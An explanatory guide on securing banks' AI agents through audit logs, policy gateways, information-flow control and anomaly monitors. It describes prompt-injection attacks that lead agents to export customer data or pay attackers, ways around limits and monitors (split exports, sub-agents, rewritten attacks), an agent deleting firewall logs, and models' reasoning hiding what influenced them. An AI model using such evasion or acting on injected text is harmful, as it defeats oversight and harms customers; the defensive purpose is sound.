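The Australian-led guidance describes an agent whose job is to install software updates. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to the log. The gateway and the tools send their entries to a separate system, using accounts that can add entries but not change or delete them. The people who run the agent shouldn't administer that system either.

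The log should also be tamper-evident, meaning that any change leaves a trace. A common method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and H is the hash function. If someone changes "40,000 rows" to "40 rows" in an entry, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

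An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the change. To detect this, the bank can send the latest hash to a separate organisation every few minutes. The intruder can't change that copy, so the recalculated hashes won't match it.

SEC Rule 17a-4 already requires US brokers to store the electronic records they must keep either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that tracks every change and can recreate the original.

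Even a perfect chain of hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every call. If an agent can reach the database without going through the gateway, the gateway's log will be intact but incomplete. The bank can find such calls by comparing the gateway's log with the database's own. Booth and colleagues also leave open the question of how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable.

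### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can use this text as a lead. If the customer-service agent wrote "the message asks me to export the mortgage list", investigators would know to look for a hidden instruction in that message.

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not about banking, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. The problem probably does, because a model can give a sensible explanation that leaves out what influenced it.

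Some suppliers also provide only a summary of the reasoning, not the text the model generated. The bank should label this text as the agent's own account and keep it separate from the facts that other systems recorded. If the agent wrote that it had exported 40 rows but the database recorded 40,000, the bank should rely on the database record.

### How long to keep the records

The main legal texts set different minimum retention periods for different kinds of record. None of them has a category for "AI agent logs", so how long an entry must be kept depends on what it contains.

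| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, for brokers | Core accounts, such as ledgers and daily records of trades | 6 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, for brokers | Orders and business communications | 3 years |
| FINRA Rule 4511, for brokers | Records that FINRA requires but that have no period of their own | 6 years |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Records needed to reconstruct material financial transactions | 5 years |
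| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Audit trails for detecting and responding to potentially serious cybersecurity events | 3 years |
| PCI DSS (contractual) | Audit logs for systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest 3 months ready for immediate analysis |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs from high-risk systems, once those duties apply | 6 months, unless other law requires longer |

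Small firms that are exempt from New York's monitoring duty are also exempt from its audit-trail rule.

A broker's agent can produce records with different retention periods in a single task. If it emails a client about a trade, the broker must keep the email for at least three years as a business communication, and the related ledger entry for six. The agent's log can refer to both records without copying them.

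The GDPR, by contrast, sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The FTC's Safeguards Rule generally requires firms to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless another law or a legitimate business need justifies keeping it. Keeping every log for six years to satisfy one rule could therefore break another. The bank should instead set a retention period for each type of entry and delete entries automatically when it ends.

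### Customer data in the log

An audit log that stores the full result of every search can easily become a second customer database. The agent's 48,000 small searches would leave 48,000 customer records in the log, where an intruder could steal them without using the agent.

Most log fields don't need customer data. The bank can record how many rows a search returned and which columns they contained, and leave out the values. It can mask all but the last four digits of a card number. It should record a token's reference number and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could copy a working token and use it.

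The bank still has to know which customers an agent looked up, so that it can count them and warn the right people after a breach. Replacing each account number with an ordinary hash protects it poorly, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes and look for matches. A keyed hash is much safer, because nobody can calculate it without a secret key, which the bank stores separately from the log.

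With a keyed hash, the same customer always gets the same code. An analyst can therefore see that an agent looked up 4,800 different customers in a day, but not who they were. If the bank later has to notify those customers, authorised staff can use the key to calculate the code for every customer and find the matches. For the 40,000-row export, a list of 32-byte codes takes less than 1.3 megabytes. The bank should save that list when the export runs, because rerunning the search a month later may return different customers.

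Keyed hashes are still personal data under the GDPR because the bank can link them back to people. The bank has to restrict who can use the key and record each use.

Customers' messages and the model's reasoning are harder to mask, because people can write anything in a complaint. OpenTelemetry makes recording full messages optional, and a bank can reasonably store them separately, restrict access more tightly and delete them sooner. It might keep the text for 90 days and the structured entries for three years, if no other rule requires it to keep the text longer. With those limits, an investigator who discovers an export after six months can see what the agent did but can't read the message that caused it. A bank can reduce that risk by keeping the text longer whenever a task sets off an alert.

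## Checking a tool call before it runs

The audit log can show that an agent exported 40,000 customer records, but by then the records may have left the bank. To prevent the export, the bank has to check the agent's request before any tool acts on it, which is what a policy gateway does.

### From request to decision

Suppose the invented bank's customer-service agent requests a £120 refund. The gateway handles the request in four steps:

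1. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway instead of the refund tool. The tool accepts calls only from the gateway, so the agent has no other way to reach it.
2. The gateway adds the agent's identity, the task number, the customer's message and the day's running totals, all from the bank's own systems.
3. It compares the call with the bank's rules for that agent and that tool.
4. It allows, blocks, trims or holds the call, and records the decision in the audit log.

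The refund is above the bank's £50 approval threshold, so the gateway holds it for a reviewer. If the agent requested a customer's full profile, the gateway could trim the request to her contact details and recent card transactions. Trimming rows is riskier than trimming fields, because an agent that requests 200 customer records and receives 50 may treat those 50 as the complete list. The gateway therefore has to indicate that some are missing.

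The facts in the second step must not come from the model. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses only tool results and the user's own messages, so the model's claim that a customer has confirmed a change has no effect on the decision.

A gateway also needs a rule for calls that nobody anticipated. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe Progent, a system that blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task. Calls should also be blocked when the gateway itself fails, because an attacker could otherwise get a call through by overloading it.

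Holding a call is harder than blocking it, because the agent may need the result before it can go on. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue with a stand-in result while a decision is pending, and delays anything that can't be reversed. In one set of open-ended tasks, those that continued past a single held action kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. For a refund, it is safer to tell the agent that the request is awaiting approval, because an agent given a stand-in result might tell the customer that her money is on its way.

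Simple rules are rarely too slow to use. The NOMOS gate took three microseconds per decision on average. When its designers instead had a second language model read the conversation and judge each call that would change a record, the average run took 74% longer.

### Instructions and enforced limits

It is still worth instructing the model in writing never to refund more than £50 without approval, because this prevents many bad requests. But only the gateway enforces the limit. It compares the refund amount with the limit, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read.

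Yu and colleagues measured the difference a gate makes in a simulated airline's customer service. They gave an agent a written policy and checked every call that changed a record. Without a gate, 66.3% of those calls broke the policy, compared with 2.6% when the gate applied rules derived from the same policy. The 66.3% falls to 36.8% if one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes. The agent completed at least as many tasks with the gate as without it.

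Strict instructions can also appear to work because they stop the agent from doing harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared stricter instructions with a gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform. No attack succeeded against either defence, although with the gate the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the attacks. The agent completed all 20 harmless tasks with the gate, but none with the stricter instructions. On a separate set of banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases with no defence, 1.9% with instructions plus a keyword filter, and 0.5% with the gate plus limits on each call's parameters. The small gap between the two defences is weak evidence, because the undefended rate was already low and the paper is a preprint by a single author. The result on harmless tasks is more useful because it shows why a bank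 shouldn't judge a defence only by the attacks it blocks.

The gateway must also be the only route to the tools. Hempel and colleagues build on a 1972 US Air Force study of the "reference monitor", a checkpoint that every action must pass through, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. They note that a check on tool calls doesn't cover a script that the agent writes and runs, so their system runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks all its file and network activity at the machine's boundary. A bank can do the same, or it can withhold tools for running code, which the customer-service agent doesn't need.

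### A policy for the export tool

The bank has forbidden its customer-service agent to export reports, but other departments have agents that need to. Suppose one of those agents prepares reminder letters for mortgage customers in a single region. On a normal day, it prepares letters for about 300 of the region's 12,000 mortgage customers. A policy for that agent's export tool could fit in a short table.

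| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fields | Name, postal address and mortgage end date only |
| Rows | At most 50 in one call |
| Customers | At most 500 different customers in any 24 hours, across all calls |
| Destination | The letters folder on the bank's internal file store |
| Time | Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Approval | Two people can approve a higher customer limit for one named task on one day |
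| Anything else | Block and log |

The row cap limits the damage from a single mistake, and the time window prevents an export from running unnoticed overnight. The list of fields limits the harm even if the other checks fail, since a thief can do less with an address alone than with an account number and balance as well. The destination rule keeps the report inside the bank, but only if no other agent can both read the letters folder and send email.

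Someone who knows the business should write the rules, and someone else should test them. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and many of the rules didn't work. For example, one policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. In a test without any checks on the rules, eight of the 14 airline rules could never have worked as intended.

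The researchers also replayed their rules against records of earlier runs that had no gate. In a telecoms test, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a payment tool in runs where the agent had completed its task. Before the letters policy goes live, a bank can replay it against its audit log in the same way to see how many of last month's legitimate exports it would have blocked.

### Three hundred small exports

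Suppose an attacker tricks the letters agent into copying all 12,000 customers. The agent makes 300 calls of 40 records each:

300 × 40 = 12,000

Every call is below the cap of 50 rows. If that were the only limit on volume, the gateway would allow them all.

With the customer limit, the attacker gets only 4% of the list. The first 12 calls export 12 × 40 = 480 customers. The gateway blocks the thirteenth call because it would bring the total to 520, which is over 500. If the agent had already exported 300 customers for that day's letters, the attacker would get only 200, in five calls.

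The gateway should count distinct customers rather than rows toward the limit, so that the agent can correct a misprint and export the same 40 people again without using up more of its allowance. It needs the list of matching customers before it releases a report, because the agent's request may not show how many there are. It also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, if 300 calls arrived at the same moment, the gateway could compare each with a total of zero and let them all through.

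The bank also has to stop the agent from getting a new allowance by creating another agent. If the letters agent could start 25 sub-agents, each with its own limit of 500, they could export the whole list in a day. The gateway should count a sub-agent's exports towards the total of the agent that started it.

A patient attacker can still take 480 customers a day and finish in 25 days. A monthly limit would help only a little, because the agent's ordinary work already covers about 6,000 customers a month. The bank has to look for unusual patterns in the log to find a slow attack like this.

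### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no effective limit on the total when its faulty software sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The software was trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC (2013).

A badly installed update activated old, defective code in the system that routed Knight's orders. The code couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control immediately before orders reached the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. Knight's financial controls couldn't stop orders that took the whole firm past its capital limits. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error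 before the market opened, but nobody acted on them that day.

A bank can make a comparison for its agents like the one Knight lacked. For the letters agent, the gateway can compare the customers in each export with the list of people due a letter. This would stop the 300-call export sooner than the daily limit would, because most of the 12,000 customers wouldn't be on that day's list.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule, which the agency adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system. It requires controls that keep total orders within pre-set credit or capital limits, and that reject orders of the wrong price or size, either one at a time or over a short period. Brokers must also catch duplicate orders before they reach the market. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning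 Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff, adds that the rule covers orders from computers as well as from people. The rule therefore requires checks before each trade that a broker's AI agent places.

The rule also requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of its limits, even when it uses another company's software to apply them. According to the SEC's staff, the broker must also be ready to show why it chose a particular limit and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. Both requirements are good models for other firms. For its export policy, a bank could prevent the agent's supplier from changing the limit of 500 and record why it chose that number.

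Firms with such a rule can still set unreasonable limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings, lists firms with unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks and total daily limits for institutional customers. Some had let a trading venue set their financial limits.

### Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive calls

An export policy limits what an agent can do, whatever prompted the action. Another defence, information-flow control, tracks where each piece of data came from and prevents untrusted text from triggering a sensitive call.

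*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that gives all data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted and the other whether the data is confidential. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind, so combining a trusted, confidential record with a stranger's email produces data labelled untrusted and confidential. Before a sensitive call runs, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted text has influenced the request.

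Applied strictly, this would stop the customer-service agent from working. Every task starts with an untrusted message from a customer, so the agent could never issue a refund. Fides avoids this by hiding the message from the main model. A separate model with no tools reads the message and can reply only with one of a fixed set of answers, such as "card fee", "overdraft" or "other". An instruction to export the customer list isn't one of those answers, so it can't reach the main model. The agent then gets the refund amount and account from the bank's own records.

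The bank's own transaction records can also contain an attacker's instructions. The bank supplies the date and amount, but the sender of a payment writes its reference text. The bank should therefore label that field as untrusted, even though it is in a trusted database.

Fides stopped every prompt injection in a standard set of tests. With its rules enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent design when both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Other strict designs have kept agents from completing many useful tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL, a 2025 system, separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 37.5% of banking tasks with its rules enforced, while the paper's own design completed about twice as many.

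Much of the loss comes from the difficulty of tracking untrusted text through a language model. In ordinary software, a program can follow a value from one variable to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a language model may paraphrase a stranger's email, summarise it, or use it to choose the next tool without copying a word. A cautious system therefore treats everything the model generates after reading untrusted text as untrusted, and blocks a lot of legitimate work.

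A less strict approach checks only the important details of a call. For a payment, the gateway might check whether the recipient's account number came from a trusted source, and allow the payment even if the agent has read a suspicious email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared both approaches on one agent. The agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks under a rule based on the source of such details, and 33.2% under Fides's stricter rule. The 33.2% figure comes from running Fides's rule in a different system, so it doesn't measure Fides itself.

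### Experiments on banking tasks

Most of these studies use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its banking section has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, most of which involve sending money to the wrong account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. Researchers count how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

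Two studies from 2026 compared several defences under the same conditions. NOMOS applies fixed rules, while Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task. Kairos also applies fixed rules but sends doubtful actions to a second language model.

| Study and agent's model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | None | 46.5% | 64.9% |
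| | Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | None | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| | Progent | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| | Kairos | 0.0% | 82.6% |

Each study was written by the designers of the system that did best in it, but the failures are informative. In most of the attacks that got past Progent in the NOMOS study, the user had asked for something like paying a bill "like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so the rules Progent wrote for that task couldn't specify one, and the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS instead allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or had paid before.

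That rule can also block legitimate payments. When there was no attack, the NOMOS agent completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 79.2% without a gate. With only 16 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but the cause of some failures was clear. The gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A bank would face the same problem with every new supplier, and could hold such payments for approval instead of blocking them.

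Kairos tested the benefit of holding calls rather than refusing them across all four sections of AgentDojo. A version that refused everything its rules couldn't approve completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, while the full version completed 85.1%. The difference in successful attacks was within normal variation. But the second model can also be fooled. In a separate test, attackers who rewrote their text over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, against 52.4% with no defence.

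A model used to judge calls can also end up stopping nearly all of them. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one such gate reduced successful attacks on banking tasks from 8.3% to zero, but only by intervening in 91% of all calls. Another intervened in 32% of calls and reduced successful attacks only slightly, to 6.9%. If a person had to review each intervention, the first gate would overwhelm a bank's staff.

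AgentDojo's attacks are now old, and newer models often resist them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 banking cases each, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A list of approved payees blocked seven calls that the models had directed to an attacker, but it did not reduce the number of successful attacks in this test, which was already zero. The list also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

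Gateways are still needed, because a model that resists a published attack may fail against a new one. But a low rate of successful attacks may be due to the model rather than the gateway. *Bounded Agents* (2026) separates the two effects by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the model had already obeyed. A bank can test its own gateway in the same way, and the result will remain useful when the supplier changes the model.

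### Harmful calls that follow the rules

A gateway can enforce only what its rules describe. In the NOMOS experiment, the gateway blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the injected text led the agent to pay somebody the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. With a different model, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases. Those payments totaled $41,250 and included four of $10,000 each in a task where the user had only asked a question.

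The rules checked whether the recipient was known, but not whether the user had requested that payment. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a specific request, though they haven't tested this. For invoices, a bank could require the recipient, amount and invoice number to match an approved purchase. Such a rule is harder to write when a customer asks the bank to "sort out" a late fee.

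False documents cause a similar problem. *FinVault* (2026) tested financial agents in 31 simulated settings based on regulatory cases. Despite existing defences, attacks succeeded in up to 50.0% of cases on average, and in 6.7% against the most robust system. The attacks included fabricated documents, according to *FinHarness* (2026). If an agent accepts a forged payslip showing that an applicant earns £60,000, it may approve a loan for a permitted amount, through the correct tool, for the right customer. The gateway can catch this only if it can check the income against another source.

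The customer-service agent can do damage even within its limits, for instance by refunding £10 to a customer who was never overcharged. The bank could tighten its rules each time it finds such a case, but every new rule also blocks some legitimate work. To catch this kind of harm, the bank has to examine calls that the gateway has already allowed.

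## Detecting misuse in the pattern of calls

A bank searches its audit log for groups of calls that add up to misuse, even though the gateway allowed each one. This matters most for agents that need broad access. The invented bank's customer-service agent can now open only the record of the customer who wrote in, but an agent that investigates fraud has to follow money between accounts, and nobody can list in advance which records it will need. Suppose the bank has a fraud agent that investigates 200 suspicious payments a day and opens about five customer records for each, or about 1,000 in all.

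### What only a sequence reveals

The fraud agent has permission to open any customer's record, so a lookup unrelated to any open case looks like all the others. The bank can find it by comparing each lookup with the payments under investigation. A few unrelated lookups are normal, because some leads turn out to be false, but 40 in an afternoon need an explanation.

Some misuse shows up only over weeks. For example, an attacker might have the mortgage-letters agent export a few extra customers' records every day without reaching its daily limit.

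A new destination can also be a warning. Suppose the fraud agent may send case files to any of 60 other banks but has only ever sent them to 12. If it sends nine files in one morning to a thirteenth bank, the cause may be a new fraud or a leak. The order of the calls matters too. The agent normally reads a payment's history before it asks an analyst to release the hold on it. If it asks first and reads the history afterwards, its recommendation can't have been based on that history.

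Misuse is hardest to detect when an agent uses an employee's credentials, because the log then contains only the employee's name. The pace may reveal the agent if it makes 200 lookups an hour, or one every 18 seconds, without a break, but an agent can also work slowly. Better signs are activity on a day when the employee is on leave, or a login from the server that runs the bank's agents, since the employee has no reason to work from there.

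### An employee's 6,637 lookups

Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, faced the same problem with a human employee, who looked up customers without a work reason from February 2022 to April 2024. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), an early order by the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, cites the bank's internal audit, which found 6,637 lookups of 3,572 customers on 460 days. The customers included 34 national politicians and 73 of the bank's staff and managers.

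That is only about 14 lookups a day, which would hardly stand out in a busy branch. The employee managed farm-business customers and had permission to search the bank's entire customer base. The bank told the authority that the lookups could in theory have been consistent with that job.

According to PPC Land's *Italy's Garante fines Intesa Sanpaolo €31.8m* (2026), the bank's alerts relied mainly on the number of queries in a set period, not on whether the employee had a reason to open the account. The first alert came on 9 October 2023, more than 19 months after the first lookup. The bank's privacy staff examined the suspicious queries in February 2024, but the lookups continued until 24 April, more than six months after the first alert. Reuters' *Italy data protection agency fines Intesa Sanpaolo $36 million over data breach* (2026) quotes the authority's statement that the lookups "went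 undetected" by internal controls, which slightly overstates the failure because an alert did go off.

The audit figures suggest two rules that would have worked better than a volume limit. Nine customers accounted for 1,333 of the lookups, or about 148 each, so a rule that counted repeated lookups of the same person could have caught those. Ten of the 34 politicians had no account at the bank at the time, so searches for them returned an empty page. A second rule could have flagged such searches, because a bank employee rarely needs to look up a famous person who isn't a customer.

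In March 2026 the authority fined Intesa Sanpaolo €31.8 million, partly for reporting the breach late and incompletely, so the amount doesn't show what weak monitoring alone would cost. The bank argued that misuse by an authorised employee is easily confused with ordinary work. The authority answered that this difficulty increases a bank's responsibility to have strong controls, according to Lewis Silkin's *Insider threat in focus* (2026).

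PPC Land reports that the authority expected Intesa Sanpaolo to require a manager's approval for lookups outside an employee's own customers, to check automatically whether the data fitted the employee's role, and to set lower alert thresholds for politicians and other public figures. The bank later began requiring a branch director's approval for such lookups when the customer isn't present. It also gave extra protection to a list of sensitive customers, which grew from 18 people to 623 within a month.

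The GDPR articles on security and accountability also apply to an AI agent's lookups, though the decision doesn't settle anything about agents. A bank that lets an agent look up any customer would find it hard to use the argument that failed for Intesa Sanpaolo.

### Why most alerts can be false

If a bank responded to this case by setting off an alert for anything slightly unusual, false alerts could outnumber real ones. Harmful calls are so rare that this can happen even when only a small share of harmless calls trigger an alert.

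Suppose the invented bank's agents make 200,000 calls a day, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, meaning that it flags 0.5% of harmless calls. It produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, is about 1.8%:

precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts = (0.9 × 20) ÷ (0.9 × 20 + 0.005 × 199,980) ≈ 0.018

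If each alert takes five minutes to check, the bank needs about 85 hours of staff time a day to find 18 harmful calls. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 20 false alerts a day and reduce the checking time to just over three hours.

| Calls that the detector checks | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000, of which 20 are harmful | 0.5% | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
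| All 200,000, of which 20 are harmful | 0.01% | 18 | about 20 | 47% |
| The 2,000 that send data out of the bank, of which 10 are harmful | 0.5% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

The last row shows that a bank can also improve precision by using the detector only where harm is more common. The detector then doesn't check the other ten harmful calls, so the bank needs another way to find them. Making the detector stricter can also leave more harmful calls undetected. If the stricter setting caught 60% of them instead of 90%, it would miss eight a day instead of two.

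Published tests of detectors rarely reflect this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits 11 studies in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, compared with 0.01% in the bank's example. None of the studies varied that share.

The researchers then tested their own detectors on records of agents' sessions. One combined simple facts about each session, such as its length and the tools it used. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

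Precision depends almost as much on the kind of harmless session as on the number. At the same 2%, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A fraud team's agents do a lot of legitimate work that looks suspicious, so precision is likely to be lower there than in a bank's mailroom.

### Three ways to search the log

Banks can look for harmful patterns with fixed rules, statistical baselines or another language model. These methods differ a good deal in what they need and how fast they work.

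| Method | Inputs | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules over time windows | The audit log and the bank's case records | Very low to run; staff time to write and adjust the rules | Seconds after a count passes its limit |
| Baseline for each agent and task | Several weeks of clean log entries | Low to run; regular retraining | Seconds for a sudden change, but days or weeks for a gradual one |
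| Second language model | The original request and the agent's calls, sometimes with their results | High, because a model has to read each session | Usually seconds or minutes after the call |

### Fixed rules over time windows

A useful rule might trigger an alert when the fraud agent opens, within 24 hours, the records of more than 20 customers who have no link to its open cases. After each lookup, software finds the case number in the log and retrieves the customers connected with that case. If the customer the agent looked up isn't among them, the software adds that customer to a list, removes entries more than 24 hours old, and counts the rest.

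An attacker who takes the records of exactly 20 customers a day never sets off this rule. A second rule with a limit of 100 customers in 30 days would catch the attack on the sixth day. Most banks will want to count customers over several time windows, so that they catch sudden thefts quickly and also detect slow ones.

False alerts often come from the records that a rule relies on. If an agent opens a newly discovered account an hour before an analyst adds it to the case, the lookup seems unrelated to the case when it happens. Emergencies also cause false alerts, since an agent investigating a fraud ring with 300 accounts will exceed many sensible limits in a morning.

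Rules hold up fairly well when the supplier updates the agent's model, because the update doesn't change which customers are unrelated. But this depends on what the rule counts. If the new model searches for each customer twice to double-check the result, the number of searches will double, while the number of different customers will stay the same.

Software can also learn rules from past sessions. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that finds stable groups of steps in an agent's work and checks whether new sessions meet the usual conditions for each group. It did better than five general-purpose language models on the designers' own test data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught, above 0.94 and that it needs labelled templates for each scenario.

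About half of TraceAegis's test sessions were anomalous. If both parts of its score were 0.94 on such data, its false-alarm rate would be 6%. At that rate, the bank's 200,000 calls a day would produce about 12,000 false alerts.

### Baselines for each agent and task

A bank can look for departures from a baseline built from the agent's own history, without having to choose a limit as it would for a fixed rule. The bank should have a separate baseline for each kind of task, because 30 lookups may be normal for a fraud case and alarming for a complaint about a card fee.

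Suppose an attacker gets the agent to look up extra people who have some distant link to each fraud case, so the rule on unrelated customers doesn't count them. The agent now opens an average of 5.5 records a case instead of 5, or 1,100 a day instead of 1,000. If its daily total normally varies by about 100, a total of 1,100 won't stand out.

A running total can reveal the change. Each day, the bank adds the number of records above 1,050, or subtracts the number below it, and never lets the total fall under zero:

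Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1,050)

Here xₜ is the number of records the agent opened that day, and Sₜ is the running total. On a normal day the total tends to fall by 50, so it stays near zero. During the attack it rises by about 50 a day. If the alert is set at 500, the bank finds out after roughly ten days, when the attacker has about 1,000 records. A lower alert level would reduce the number of records taken, but ordinary busy weeks would set off more false alerts.

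Baselines can also cover the order of calls. If the agent read the payment history first in 9,990 of its last 10,000 cases, a case where it didn't is unusual enough to review. At 200 cases a day, the bank would get about one alert a week even if nothing was wrong.

The main weakness is that misuse can become part of the baseline. The Intesa Sanpaolo employee made unjustified lookups on hundreds of days, so a baseline built from their own history would soon have included them. Comparing the employee with others in the same job would have worked better. A bank with several agents of one type can likewise compare them with each other, which also helps on days when a system failure makes all of them busy.

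A model update can make the old baseline useless. The new version may open seven records where the old one opened five because it is more thorough. The bank can run last month's cases through the new version in a test system, build a provisional baseline from the results, and rely more on fixed rules for the first few weeks. If it builds the new baseline only from live work, the baseline could include an attack that starts the same week as the update and treat it as normal activity.

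New tools cause similar problems. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that reads the order in which an agent calls its tools. It scored 0.936 when it could recognise every tool. When the researchers hid all the tool names, its score fell to 0.674 and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. It no longer outperformed simpler detectors when about half the calls used unfamiliar tools. One that ignored tool names scored 0.830 regardless of how many were hidden.

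The researchers found a fairly easy remedy in hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training, so that the detector learned to work without them. Its false-alarm rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, although its score still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 when it recognised no tools. For a bank, the practical lesson is to retrain the detector before an agent gets new tools, rather than waiting for a flood of alerts.

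### A second language model as reviewer

Rules and baselines rely on counts, so they can miss a single odd call that no one thought to count. A language model can check whether the agent's actions fit the customer's request. If a customer complained about a card fee and the agent then exported a list of mortgages, the model could flag the mismatch without a preset limit or a history of past calls.

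Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security tools. At each step, a model reads the user's request and all the agent's calls so far, and answers whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. One "yes" flags the whole session. The model doesn't see what the tools returned, so instructions hidden in an email or a web page can't reach it directly, but it also can't check the evidence behind a call. It could see that the agent refunded £10, but not whether the account showed two charges.

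Rereading the session at every step takes a lot of computation. Suppose a session has ten steps of 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Reading it once takes 5,000 tokens, while reading everything so far after each step takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500. At ten calls a session, monitoring the bank's 200,000 daily calls this way would take 550 million tokens a day. Reading each session once at the end would take less than a fifth as many, but the bank would learn about an export only after the session ended.

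The researchers ran AlignmentCheck with two models on two test datasets, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. AgentDojo is the set of simulated tasks used in many of the gateway experiments. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial sessions from five kinds of work, including banking, and some of its harmless sessions resemble attacks.

| Test data | Reviewing model | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are hijacked |
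|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The reviewers caught most of the attacks, but all of them raised far too many false alarms to work alone. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 3.8%, would produce 7,600 false alerts if it applied to each of the bank's 200,000 calls.

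Changing the reviewing model can raise or lower the number of false alarms. In these tests, with the same instructions, the much newer Claude model gave far fewer false alarms than Llama on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift. A bank should therefore keep the reviewer on a fixed version and retest it before any change. Updating the agent's own model affects the reviewer less than it would affect a baseline, because the reviewer checks each call against the request. The reviewer may still misjudge a new version of the agent that reaches the same result in an unfamiliar way.

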